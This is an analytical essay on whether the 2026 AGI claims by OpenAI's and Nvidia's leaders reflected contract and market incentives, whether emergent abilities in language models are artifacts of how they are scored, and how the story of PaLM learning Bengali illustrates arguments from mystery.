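The deal also changed what Microsoft stood to gain. Under the old terms, it would lose rights if AGI arrived. Now it was a large shareholder in OpenAI, its licence no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. If investors came to believe that OpenAI had built AGI, Microsoft would probably benefit.

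### The months before Astra

OpenAI's executives described AGI as increasingly close during 2026. In April, before the clause ended, Brockman said in an interview for Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models could go was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". Musk's lawsuit went to trial that spring, and *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, a news update from the trial, reports his explanation that the models were smart but "not fully connected to the world". In July Altman told a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, was already near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

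Shortly before the Astra launch, Altman changed his tone again. On the Sources podcast, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported. In the same conversation, he said AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". When asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he said, "I don't think it matters".

### What OpenAI claimed in September

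Brockman briefed reporters on 3 September, the day of the launch. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account from The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

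That reply is the most direct evidence that the clause had affected how OpenAI talked, because Brockman brought up the contract when the question turned to a formal declaration. A year earlier, a "yes" could have started a dispute over Microsoft's rights. Siegler concluded that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term, which OpenAI could now use with no downside.

News reports disagreed about how much OpenAI had claimed. Kagi News (2026), which summarises other outlets, reported that OpenAI said Astra had crossed the AGI threshold, and included the charter's definition of AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company said Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI. Constantin (2026) was headlined *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, but the article quotes Brockman leaving that decision to the reader, as Axios also reported.

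In its own launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI did not claim to have reached AGI. The letters "AGI" appear in the body of the post only in the names of the ARC-AGI tests. OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but the post is mostly about tasks such as filling in forms and making slides.

The post's plain language was probably deliberate. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, the interviewer said the post was very matter-of-fact compared with those of competitors. Brockman replied that his team thinks hard about how to present its work. He was also a little more cautious about AGI than he had been at the briefing, saying that "we're into the AGI era now" but that most people's threshold might fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one.

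TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. Because the charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, a GDPval score would have helped readers judge the claim more than most of the scores OpenAI published. OpenAI may have left it out because the result was poor, or it may simply have stopped using the test.

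OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Information Age put the company's value at more than $852 billion. The financial interest in AGI had therefore moved from the contract to the stock market, where excitement about Astra could raise the share price. OpenAI had reason to be cautious too, because investors can sue over misleading statements, and a president's personal opinion is harder to attack in court than a company's formal claim. Altman's comments fit the sales explanation less well, because a company planning to sell its shares on the strength of AGI would be unlikely to want its chief executive to call the term irrelevant shortly beforehand.

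### Huang's second declaration

In his post of 6 September, Jensen Huang said for the second time that year that AGI was here. The first time was in March, when he made his remark about a billion-dollar company and also pointed to the success of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* adds a third statement, from Nvidia's earnings call on 26 August. Huang told investors that AGI made little sense as a milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks. He said what mattered was that AI had become productive and profitable, and that it needed more computing power.

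Eleven days later he announced AGI without that qualification, and noted that 400,000 more Nvidia chips would soon come online. Astra's release in between could have changed his mind. But he changed his view of AGI twice in six months while maintaining throughout that the world needed more chips.

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on general intelligence, examined both men's statements on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, and found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities involved. It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. OpenAI had just announced a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem,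 a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it.

The AGI Society attributes Brockman's "we're there" to the Stratechery interview, where he doesn't say it, but this error doesn't affect its main finding. The contract's old $100 billion test was an odd measure of intelligence, but it was at least a definition that an accountant could have tried to apply.

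### Academics who said it first

Seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had confidently argued in the Nature article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AGI already existed. Of the four academics, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen works on linguistics. The philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes their claim that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

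They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth, meaning strong performance within each. They decide what counts as enough by looking at clear cases of intelligence, most obviously people. No person is good at everything, so a machine doesn't have to be perfect or superintelligent to qualify. They conclude that the large language models of early 2026 met this standard.

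None of the four was writing as an employee of an AI company. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes them as faculty at its San Diego campus and says that Nature invited the article, which followed a year of discussion among them. Faculty can still have shares, consulting fees or research money from industry. A bold article in Nature also brings attention, though one arguing that AGI was nowhere near would probably have attracted about as much. Their salaries did not depend on whether AGI had arrived, whereas Brockman's and Huang's fortunes partly do. A purely financial motive therefore doesn't easily explain their belief that AGI has arrived, even if it explains the same belief in some executives.

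Their independence doesn't make them right. Salvaggio (2026) objects in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the argument is circular. Engineers design language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so such text cannot also be the evidence that the models think. This objection has some force for conversation or consolation, where a convincing imitation may be all there is to observe. It has much less force for tasks with a right answer, and Salvaggio concedes that code either runs or doesn't. Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the *Nature* piece changes what AGI has historically meant and confuses success on individual tasks with general intelligence.

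The article also appeared while the AGI clause was still in force. That same month, OpenAI's plans with Amazon conflicted with the Azure contract. OpenAI could have taken the article to the expert panel as a case already made by respectable academics, but there is no sign that it did.

### The clause, the share sale and the new model

Between April and September 2026, the clause ended, a share sale came closer, and OpenAI finished a much better model. Any of these could have made Brockman more willing to say that AGI had arrived. The evidence covers only one company and about a dozen dated remarks, which is too little to measure how much each event mattered.

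The order of events offers slight evidence about what prompted the declaration. Altman was still calling AGI close in July, more than two months after the clause ended, so the end of the clause did not lead immediately to a declaration. Brockman's announcement came with the launch of Astra, which favours the new model as an explanation. But a company also most wants attention at a launch, so it had a motive to exaggerate the claim at the same time as it presented the evidence.

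Before the contract changed, some people whom the clause never bound were already saying that AGI had arrived. The Nature article said so in February, and Huang did in March. Opinion was already moving, and OpenAI's executives were slower than some outsiders to make the claim. Legal caution would explain the delay, but so would a stricter idea of AGI, since Brockman was still at 80% in the spring.

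A flexible enough account of self-interest can explain every stage. One could say that OpenAI avoided the subject in 2025 because it needed Microsoft, and spoke up in 2026 because it needed shareholders. If it had declared AGI in 2025 and gone quiet in 2026, one could say that it wanted to escape from Microsoft and then feared lawsuits from investors. The simpler account, in which OpenAI declares AGI when the contract rewards it for doing so, does make a prediction, which turned out to be wrong.

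Brockman made his boldest statement when it had no contractual consequences and no panel would examine it. He may well have meant it, but it is weaker evidence than the same words would have been a year earlier. If OpenAI sells shares to the public, its prospectus will be a better guide to what the company believes.

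## Are emergent abilities a property of models or of the way they are measured?

Claims about emergent abilities are easier to check than announcements of AGI, because anyone with a language model's answers can score them in several ways and see whether a sudden improvement remains. In 2022, a team mostly from Google, then building some of the world's largest models, described skills that only large models had. A year later, three researchers at Stanford suggested that many of these skills were a "mirage".

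Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Its average error in these predictions is called the loss. By 2022, researchers could predict quite accurately how far the loss would fall if they built a larger model and trained it for longer. Scores on particular tasks were harder to predict.

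### Skills that only large models had

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a graph of scores against model size, scores for such an ability stay near chance and then rise steeply. The paper concluded that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

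"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" relied mostly on previously published results from five main families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. One test involved adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA until 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

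A third test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing. So GPT-3's own developers did not foresee that a larger model with a similar design would succeed.

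Many of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers. Two members of the team went through 210 of these by hand and labelled 67 as emergent. They said the labels were partly subjective, because there is no set threshold for how close to guessing counts as "near-random", and they published the full list. The list also includes 58 tasks on which scores rose smoothly. Factors other than size also mattered. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat guessing where GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large had not, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data.

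Rogers and Luccioni, in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023), found at least four meanings of "emergent" in research on language models. One covers anything a model learned without direct training, which is roughly what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had in mind when they argued that AGI had arrived. Another includes skills that a model was trained for without its developers knowing. Evidence that an ability is emergent in one sense doesn't show that it is emergent in another. For example, a steep rise in performance with scale doesn't show whether the training data contained thousands of similar problems.

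### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Suppose a model has to write a ten-token answer that counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, the probability of a correct answer is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
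| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

A model that improves from five correct tokens out of ten to eight has learned a great deal, but its score for complete answers only reaches 11%. Going from nine to 9.9 is a much smaller improvement, yet it raises the score from 35% to 90%. If we plotted only the last column, the model would seem to gain the ability suddenly. A short test exaggerates this effect. With a hundred questions, a model in the top row would score exactly zero about nine times out of ten, even though it gets half the tokens right.

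The same reasoning applies to one of the best-known jumps, GPT-3's improvement on three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores of 1% for the model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for the one with 13 billion and 80% for the one with 175 billion. If we treat every answer as four digits that all have to be right, those scores correspond to getting about 32%, 53% and 95% of the digits right. This calculation is rough, since some answers have only three digits and mistakes aren't really independent, but it makes the improvement look more gradual. There was also no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so nobody could see how sudden the rise was.

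### Scoring the same answers differently

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this arithmetic into predictions and tested them, first on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted only perfect answers, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens had to be changed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With many more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model gave perfect answers more often than chance.

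They could not do the same for most other models, which the companies kept private, so they turned to the published BIG-Bench results. Of 39 scoring methods, at most five showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the abilities that the Google team had labelled emergent appeared under just two, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the model rates the right option highest and nothing otherwise. That share alone doesn't show that the scoring methods produced the jumps, because it would also be high if most tasks used these two methods anyway. In a more direct test, they took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump and rescored them with the Brier score, which uses the probability that the model gives to each option, and the jumps disappeared.

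The last experiment used image models, in which nobody seemed to have reported emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell steadily as the networks grew. The researchers then invented a score that counted only photographs with an error below a fixed cut-off, and the larger networks suddenly appeared to gain the ability to reconstruct them. A different model improved steadily at recognising single handwritten characters, but seemed to improve abruptly when it had to get several right in a row.

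These image experiments show that a scoring method can create a jump by itself, but not that it created every jump in language models. The Stanford team wrote that only some of the claimed abilities appeared to be mirages, and that large language models might still have emergent abilities.

### Does partial credit measure the right thing?

The Google team had anticipated part of this criticism, warning in its 2022 paper that exact match could hide gradual progress on long answers. To check, the team rescored three tasks with methods that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. These methods included BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a model's wording with a reference answer. But Schaeffer and colleagues later showed in simulations that BLEU and ROUGE can also change sharply when the error rate changes slightly. BLEU, for instance, rewards runs of matching words, so one wrong word can spoil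 several runs.

Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's first author, defended emergence on other grounds. His blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* points out that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is hard to see why it should earn partial credit. The same applies to a computer program that almost runs or a proof with one false step. Even if *p* rises smoothly, a model that succeeds 90% of the time is much more useful to people who need complete answers than one that succeeds 11% of the time.

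This is a good defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't show that the jumps were unpredictable, which was the more worrying part of the original claim. If *p* rises smoothly and the answer is always ten tokens long, we could work out in advance roughly when the model will become useful. Wei replied that he had seen no substantial evidence of anyone doing this. He and his colleagues had measured the loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved even while accuracy stayed near chance, but they could not use it to predict when accuracy would rise sharply. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, likewise complained to Quanta Magazine (2024) that the Stanford paper didn't explain how to predict which measures would jump, or when.

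### A threshold in the loss

A small model trained for longer can beat a large one, so comparing models by size can mislead. Meta's LLaMA-13B outscored the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss instead. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them twelve tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

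On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and two sets of maths word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. The turning point remained when Du and colleagues rescored the two exams using the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually.

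Their results with the Brier score were more complicated, and they show a problem with smooth scores in general. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. With four options, a model that gives a wrong answer a probability of 100% scores 2, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore improve its score a lot just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. On the two exams, the Brier score did fall before the threshold, but it was still no better than the 0.75 a model would get by giving every option the same probability.

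The 2022 paper had reported something similar for three multiple-choice tasks. Larger models gave less extreme probabilities to both right and wrong answers, which reduced the loss while accuracy stayed flat. At a certain size, the right answers became more probable than the wrong ones, and accuracy rose. On tasks like these, a smooth curve may partly reflect models learning to hedge, so it doesn't prove that they were gradually acquiring the skill. This objection doesn't apply to the Stanford team's arithmetic results, where the models were getting more digits right.

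Du and colleagues proposed defining an ability as emergent if models with a lower loss have it and models with a higher loss don't. Their data is good evidence that scoring methods don't explain every case of emergence. However, scores began to rise gradually rather than abruptly once the loss fell below 2.2, and they checked continuous scores on only two of the four tests. The 2.2 threshold also depends on the training text and how developers divide it into tokens, so it can't be applied to other companies' models.

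### Looking inside the models

Both sides had argued mainly about scores, which don't show what changes inside a model when it improves. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) points out that a smooth curve can hide abrupt changes, because a model that learns several things abruptly but at different times may improve smoothly on average. The newest experiments have therefore followed individual skills during training.

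*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small public models called Pythia in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size that differed in their random starting values. In one task, a model sees a sequence of digits, then most of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next digit. The probability it gave to the right digit stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at a different time in each version. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, while all twenty of the largest did.

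The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it uses when predicting the next one. At the jump, some heads went from spreading their attention roughly evenly to focusing it on the tokens needed for copying. When they put the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the copy of the model saved just before it, most of the missing performance appeared. This is much stronger evidence than a steep curve, because it identifies a change inside the model and shows that making the change produces the skill.

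Chance may also have affected the original 2022 graphs. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhao and others, which found that on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail completely, depending on their random starting values. Larger models succeed more often. The 2022 graphs had only one model of each size, because researchers don't train several copies of a model as large as GPT-3 to compare them. If the smaller models happened to fail because of their starting values, the graph would show a jump where the average of many models would have shown a gradual rise.

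These were very small models doing simple tasks, and the largest had less than one four-hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. Their jumps also came during training, whereas the 2022 claim was about what happens as models get larger. Still, *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) expects jumps to become gradual under continuous scores, but accepts that a break in a continuous score would count against this explanation. The Pythia results come close to such a break. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures, including the length and variety of the words a model produces, change abruptly at the same point.

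A larger model may also seem to have a new skill because it has become better at copying the worked examples in its prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score, removing these examples, rewording the prompt, separating easy questions from hard ones, and looking for changes inside the model before its score jumps. Few of the 67 BIG-Bench abilities have been tested in all these ways. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all, and that researchers still can't say which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

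### Emergence without a jump

Krakauer and colleagues, all affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre, think most of this debate has been about the wrong thing. They argue that in physics, a property is emergent when it allows a new, simpler description of a system that still predicts its behaviour. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and mass to predict how it flows without following each molecule. This doesn't require a sudden change, so an abrupt curve isn't necessary for emergence.

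A jump in performance isn't sufficient for emergence either. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last loop, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence. Training makes the comparison with water even harder, because it adjusts every part of a language model individually, using an enormous amount of human knowledge. Some of a model's behaviour may be more like something programmed into it than like the flow of a liquid. To show emergence, researchers would have to find the simpler description inside the model and show that the model relies on it.

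One candidate is OthelloGPT, a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which it had never seen. This result did not involve making the model larger or a jump in any score. But a later study described the representation as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the model used it to choose moves was weak. Krakauer and colleagues considered the case for emergence in language models incomplete. The Pythia experiments, in which a few kinds of attention head explain a skill, are closer to what they ask for, but only for very simple skills.

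The Santa Fe definition has the advantage of not depending on who was surprised or which score they used. But safety researchers want to know whether the next model could do something dangerous that its developers hadn't expected. A model could do that without having a simple internal description, and an ability that meets the definition could appear exactly when developers expected it.

### What could a motive explain?

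Twelve of the sixteen people who wrote the 2022 paper worked at Google or DeepMind, which share a parent company. Wei and colleagues themselves noted that work on emergent abilities "incentivizes scaling language models", which their employers were unusually well placed to do, so they had an interest in the result. But the paper includes much that someone protecting a conclusion would have preferred to leave out. It reports that loss improved while accuracy stayed flat, lists dozens of tasks that no model could do, and provides every label critics would need to check its judgments.

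The team may have shown a weaker bias. They argued that exact match couldn't be the whole explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require long answers. But they reported in their own appendix that accuracy can hide gradual improvement on multiple-choice tasks too, and they still called those tasks emergent. On Kunda's account, people who want a conclusion may give too little weight to evidence against it. The team also had a reason to keep the term that doesn't depend on motive, since the gradual improvement hadn't helped them predict when accuracy would rise.

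It's also unclear which answer would have benefited Google more. Sudden new abilities suggest that the next model might do something extraordinary, which is a reason to build it. Smooth curves suggest that spending more will reliably produce a better model, which investors might like even more. OpenAI had as much reason as Google to encourage scaling, and after the Stanford paper appeared, one of its researchers said the company had made similar observations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023).

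The critics had ties to the industry. Google helped fund their paper, and Schaeffer had interned at Meta and Google DeepMind by 2024, when Imbue published its interview *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford*. They thanked Tatsunori Hashimoto, a member of the 2022 team, for feedback, and Wei thanked Hashimoto for discussions about the reply. Stanford's AI institute hosted both sides, since it had also published Wei and Bommasani's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Academics have their own incentives to overturn a famous result, and Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Two of the four people behind the loss thresholds worked at Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that also helped fund the research, but the four wrote that their paper should not be read as a push for larger models.

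The critics made at least one mistake that favoured their argument. They warned that some jumps would appear by chance among about a million combinations of task, score and model family, but the figures they give multiply to about 88,000. Their warning is still sound, and a single mistake is at least as likely to come from carelessness as from bias.

Convention and convenience explain the choice of scores better than bias does. Most BIG-Bench tasks already had a preferred scoring method when the Google team sorted them. Exact match is easy to calculate and needs only the text of an answer, while the Brier score needs the model's probabilities, which companies often keep private. The BIG-Bench researchers, including Wei, had already reported that probabilities could improve smoothly while accuracy jumped. The hand-labelling was more open to bias, because two people writing a paper about emergence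 decided which curves counted. Someone could easily test this by having people who don't know the study's purpose label the same curves without titles.

### Wishful names

The language used in this research may have misled people more than the scores did. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who uses such a name has assumed what he was supposed to prove, and may mislead "a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott suggested naming the part "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood, in a passage that the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces.

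Melanie Mitchell, one of the three researchers behind the Santa Fe definition, extended the warning to benchmarks in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure, and a high score leads to headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". A test's name was never good evidence that AI could read well, although AI has become far better at reading since 2021.

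The 2022 paper contains several such names. It groups BIG-Bench tasks by keywords that the tasks' submitters chose, and the keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks included truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. If we read that emotional understanding has emerged, we may not ask what the test contains, as we probably would if we read that scores on test G0034 rose sharply in a model with 137 billion parameters. Rogers and Luccioni make a similar point about the word "ability", which makes a model sound more like a person than "property" does.

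"Mirage" is also a loaded word, because it suggests that there was nothing there, when the larger models were much better at arithmetic. The Stanford paper's title was a question, but Stanford HAI turned it into a statement, quoted Schaeffer saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", and added that AGI would be foreseeable. *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited the paper while playing down fears of sudden danger. Enthusiasts exaggerated emergence at least as much, as in the 2023 story that a Google model had taught itself Bengali. But the paper's experiments covered only arithmetic, BIG-Bench and small image models, so they couldn't show that people would see AGI coming, and the paper hadn't claimed that they would.

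## Is the appeal to emergence an argument from what we do not understand?

The story that a Google model had taught itself Bengali appealed to people partly because nobody seemed able to explain it. Some people compare claims like this with "god of the gaps" reasoning, in which a believer takes whatever science can't yet explain as evidence of God. Any gap argument attributes something unexplained to a favoured cause without independent evidence for it. Emergence can become such a cause if people use the word for anything they don't understand about a language model.

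### Why theologians rejected the god of the gaps

Christians were among the first to criticise this reasoning. Henry Drummond, a Scottish evangelist, complained in lectures in 1893 about believers who searched science for "gaps which they will fill up with God". Drummond accepted evolution and thought God worked through all of nature, so he saw no need to look for exceptions. Counterbalance's *God of the Gaps* credits its title phrase to Charles Coulson, whose book on the subject came out in 1955, but Ernest Barnes, the Bishop of Birmingham, had used it in 1933.

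Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German theologian, gave the best-known objection to arguments from what we do not understand in a letter from a Nazi prison in May 1944. If believers use God to fill the gaps in human knowledge, he wrote, God is "continually in retreat" as knowledge grows. He wanted people to find God "in what we know, not in what we don't know". Coulson, an Oxford mathematician and Methodist, agreed that such gaps have an "unpreventable habit of shrinking". He thought it a "fatal step" to give religion its own territory beyond the reach of science. Science Meets Religion quotes his two reasons: people who are both scientists and Christians can't divide themselves between two authorities, and setting a boundary encourages scientists to keep crossing it.

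These writers worried mainly about what gap arguments do to faith, but the arguments also have a logical fault. Our inability to explain how life began is a fact about the state of biology, and it is compatible with both divine creation and a chemical process that nobody has found yet.

Both objections apply to AI. If a company's case for a model's intelligence rests on nobody understanding how it works, the case gets weaker every time researchers learn how part of the model works.

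### Who has compared AI with the god of the gaps?

People have made the "god of the gaps" comparison mostly in informal discussion, and not always against enthusiasts. In a comment on *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader reported asking a language model what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The dog chased the cat but it got away", and getting the right answer every time. The reader accused sceptics of "god of the gaps" thinking, in which anything a language model learns to do no longer counts.

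Published critics have tended to make related comparisons. ACM Queue, a computing magazine, discusses the idea that GPT-4 was an early AGI alongside "cargo cult science", a phrase the physicist Richard Feynman based on Pacific islanders who built replica landing strips and expected supply planes to arrive. The website Out of the Software Crisis argues that people who talk to ChatGPT fill in the gaps with their own memories and imagination, then credit the program with intelligence. William Dembski, in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, calls AGI a religious ideology. He is best known for defending intelligent design, the claim that some features of living things require a designer, which critics have long called a god-of-the-gaps argument.

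### Arguing from mystery

The comparison is easier to judge with the AI arguments written out. One of them concerns what models can already do:

1. A model does something impressive that nobody trained it to do.
2. Nobody can explain how the model does it.
3. Therefore, general intelligence has emerged in the model.

The step from 2 to 3 fails. An unexplained skill is evidence of general intelligence only if unexplained skills are more common in generally intelligent models than in other models. Suppose researchers can't explain 95% of what any large model does, whether or not it is generally intelligent. Learning that translation is one of the unexplained skills then doesn't change the odds that the model is generally intelligent, because translation was just as likely to be unexplained in either case. The 95% is invented, but researchers needed careful experiments to explain even how the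 tiny Pythia models copy a string of digits, which nobody would call general intelligence.

The conclusion is also much broader than the premises, because one surprising skill does not show that a model has a wide range of skills. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which they define as using simplified internal descriptions to solve a broad range of problems. Someone who has found an emergent capability would still need to show that the model uses such descriptions, and that it solves a broad range of problems with them.

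Not everyone who thinks AGI has arrived argues this way. The *Nature* article by Chen and colleagues relied on performance, and Salvaggio traces its argument to functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of how it works and behaves, whatever it is made of. Critics can reject functionalism, but it doesn't depend on ignorance about the models.

### How PaLM learned Bengali

The Bengali story contains most of the argument from mystery, and researchers have since checked the story in unusual detail. CBS broadcast it on 16 April 2023, in a 60 Minutes episode about Google. Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine that February, and Fortune (2023) described the interviews as part of a "PR offensive" by a very worried Google.

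In Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, the narrator calls emergent properties the "most mysterious" of the AI issues discussed. He says a Google program adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, says that after very little prompting in Bengali, the program "can now translate all of Bengali". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, adds that people in the field call this aspect of AI a "black box".

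The broadcast's narrator, not Google, said that the program had learned Bengali without training. Still, nobody from Google corrected this in the broadcast, and Quartz reported it as something Manyika had discussed. People often remember it as Google's claim about its chatbot, Bard, but CBS said that the program was PaLM, a language model that Google later used in Bard, according to The Daily Beast's *60 Minutes Made a Shockingly Wrong Claim About Google's AI Chatbot Bard*.

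Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM listed Bengali in the training data. Bengali made up only 0.026% of that data, according to BuzzFeed News, but the full dataset contained 780 billion tokens, and The Daily Beast puts the Bengali text at about 194 million tokens.

A Google spokesman, Jason Post, replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, but nobody had trained it to translate between them, so translation was still an emergent capability. This is a more defensible claim than the one viewers heard. Pichai had gone further in 2022, saying that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations.

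Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), two of whom worked at Google, tested that idea in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* by searching PaLM's training data. They used one program to find passages that mixed English with another language, and another to match sentences with the same meaning. They found 43,046 matching pairs in Bengali and English, and more than 800,000 documents or fragments in Bengali alone. Automatic matching makes mistakes, especially in languages with little text online, but Pichai's statement could be true only if every one of those matches were wrong.

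The team then tested how much accidental translations mattered. They trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and replaced the passages containing translations, about 0.5% of the training text, with other text that mixed languages. They scored the models' translations into English with BLEU, where 100 means a perfect match with the reference translation. For French, German, Spanish and Italian, without worked examples, the average score fell from 12.5 to 5.1 for the 1-billion-parameter model, but only from 24.0 to 22.2 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

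Translated text therefore explains part of the skill, and the larger model depended on it less, which gives Post's claim some support. When the team removed nearly all the non-English text, the larger model could still translate from a few languages, all written in the Latin alphabet. The experiment can't settle the question for Bengali, which belonged to a group of languages that these models could barely translate. Even with the translated passages included, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.6 on that group.

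Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked how anyone had tested the claim about translating "all of Bengali". Results from Briakou and colleagues partly answer her question. The full PaLM could translate English into Bengali, but its success depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers labelled the languages in English, as is usual, only about two-thirds of its answers were in Bengali. When they wrote each language's name in that language, the figure rose to 99.5%.

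AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) reports that Margaret Mitchell suspected Google's executives didn't understand how PaLM worked and had an incentive not to. This would fit Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, but the executives may simply not have read the paper, and CBS had its own interest in a mysterious story. Google's interest didn't prevent the correction. Its researchers published the figures Mitchell used, and two of them helped write the study that contradicted Pichai.

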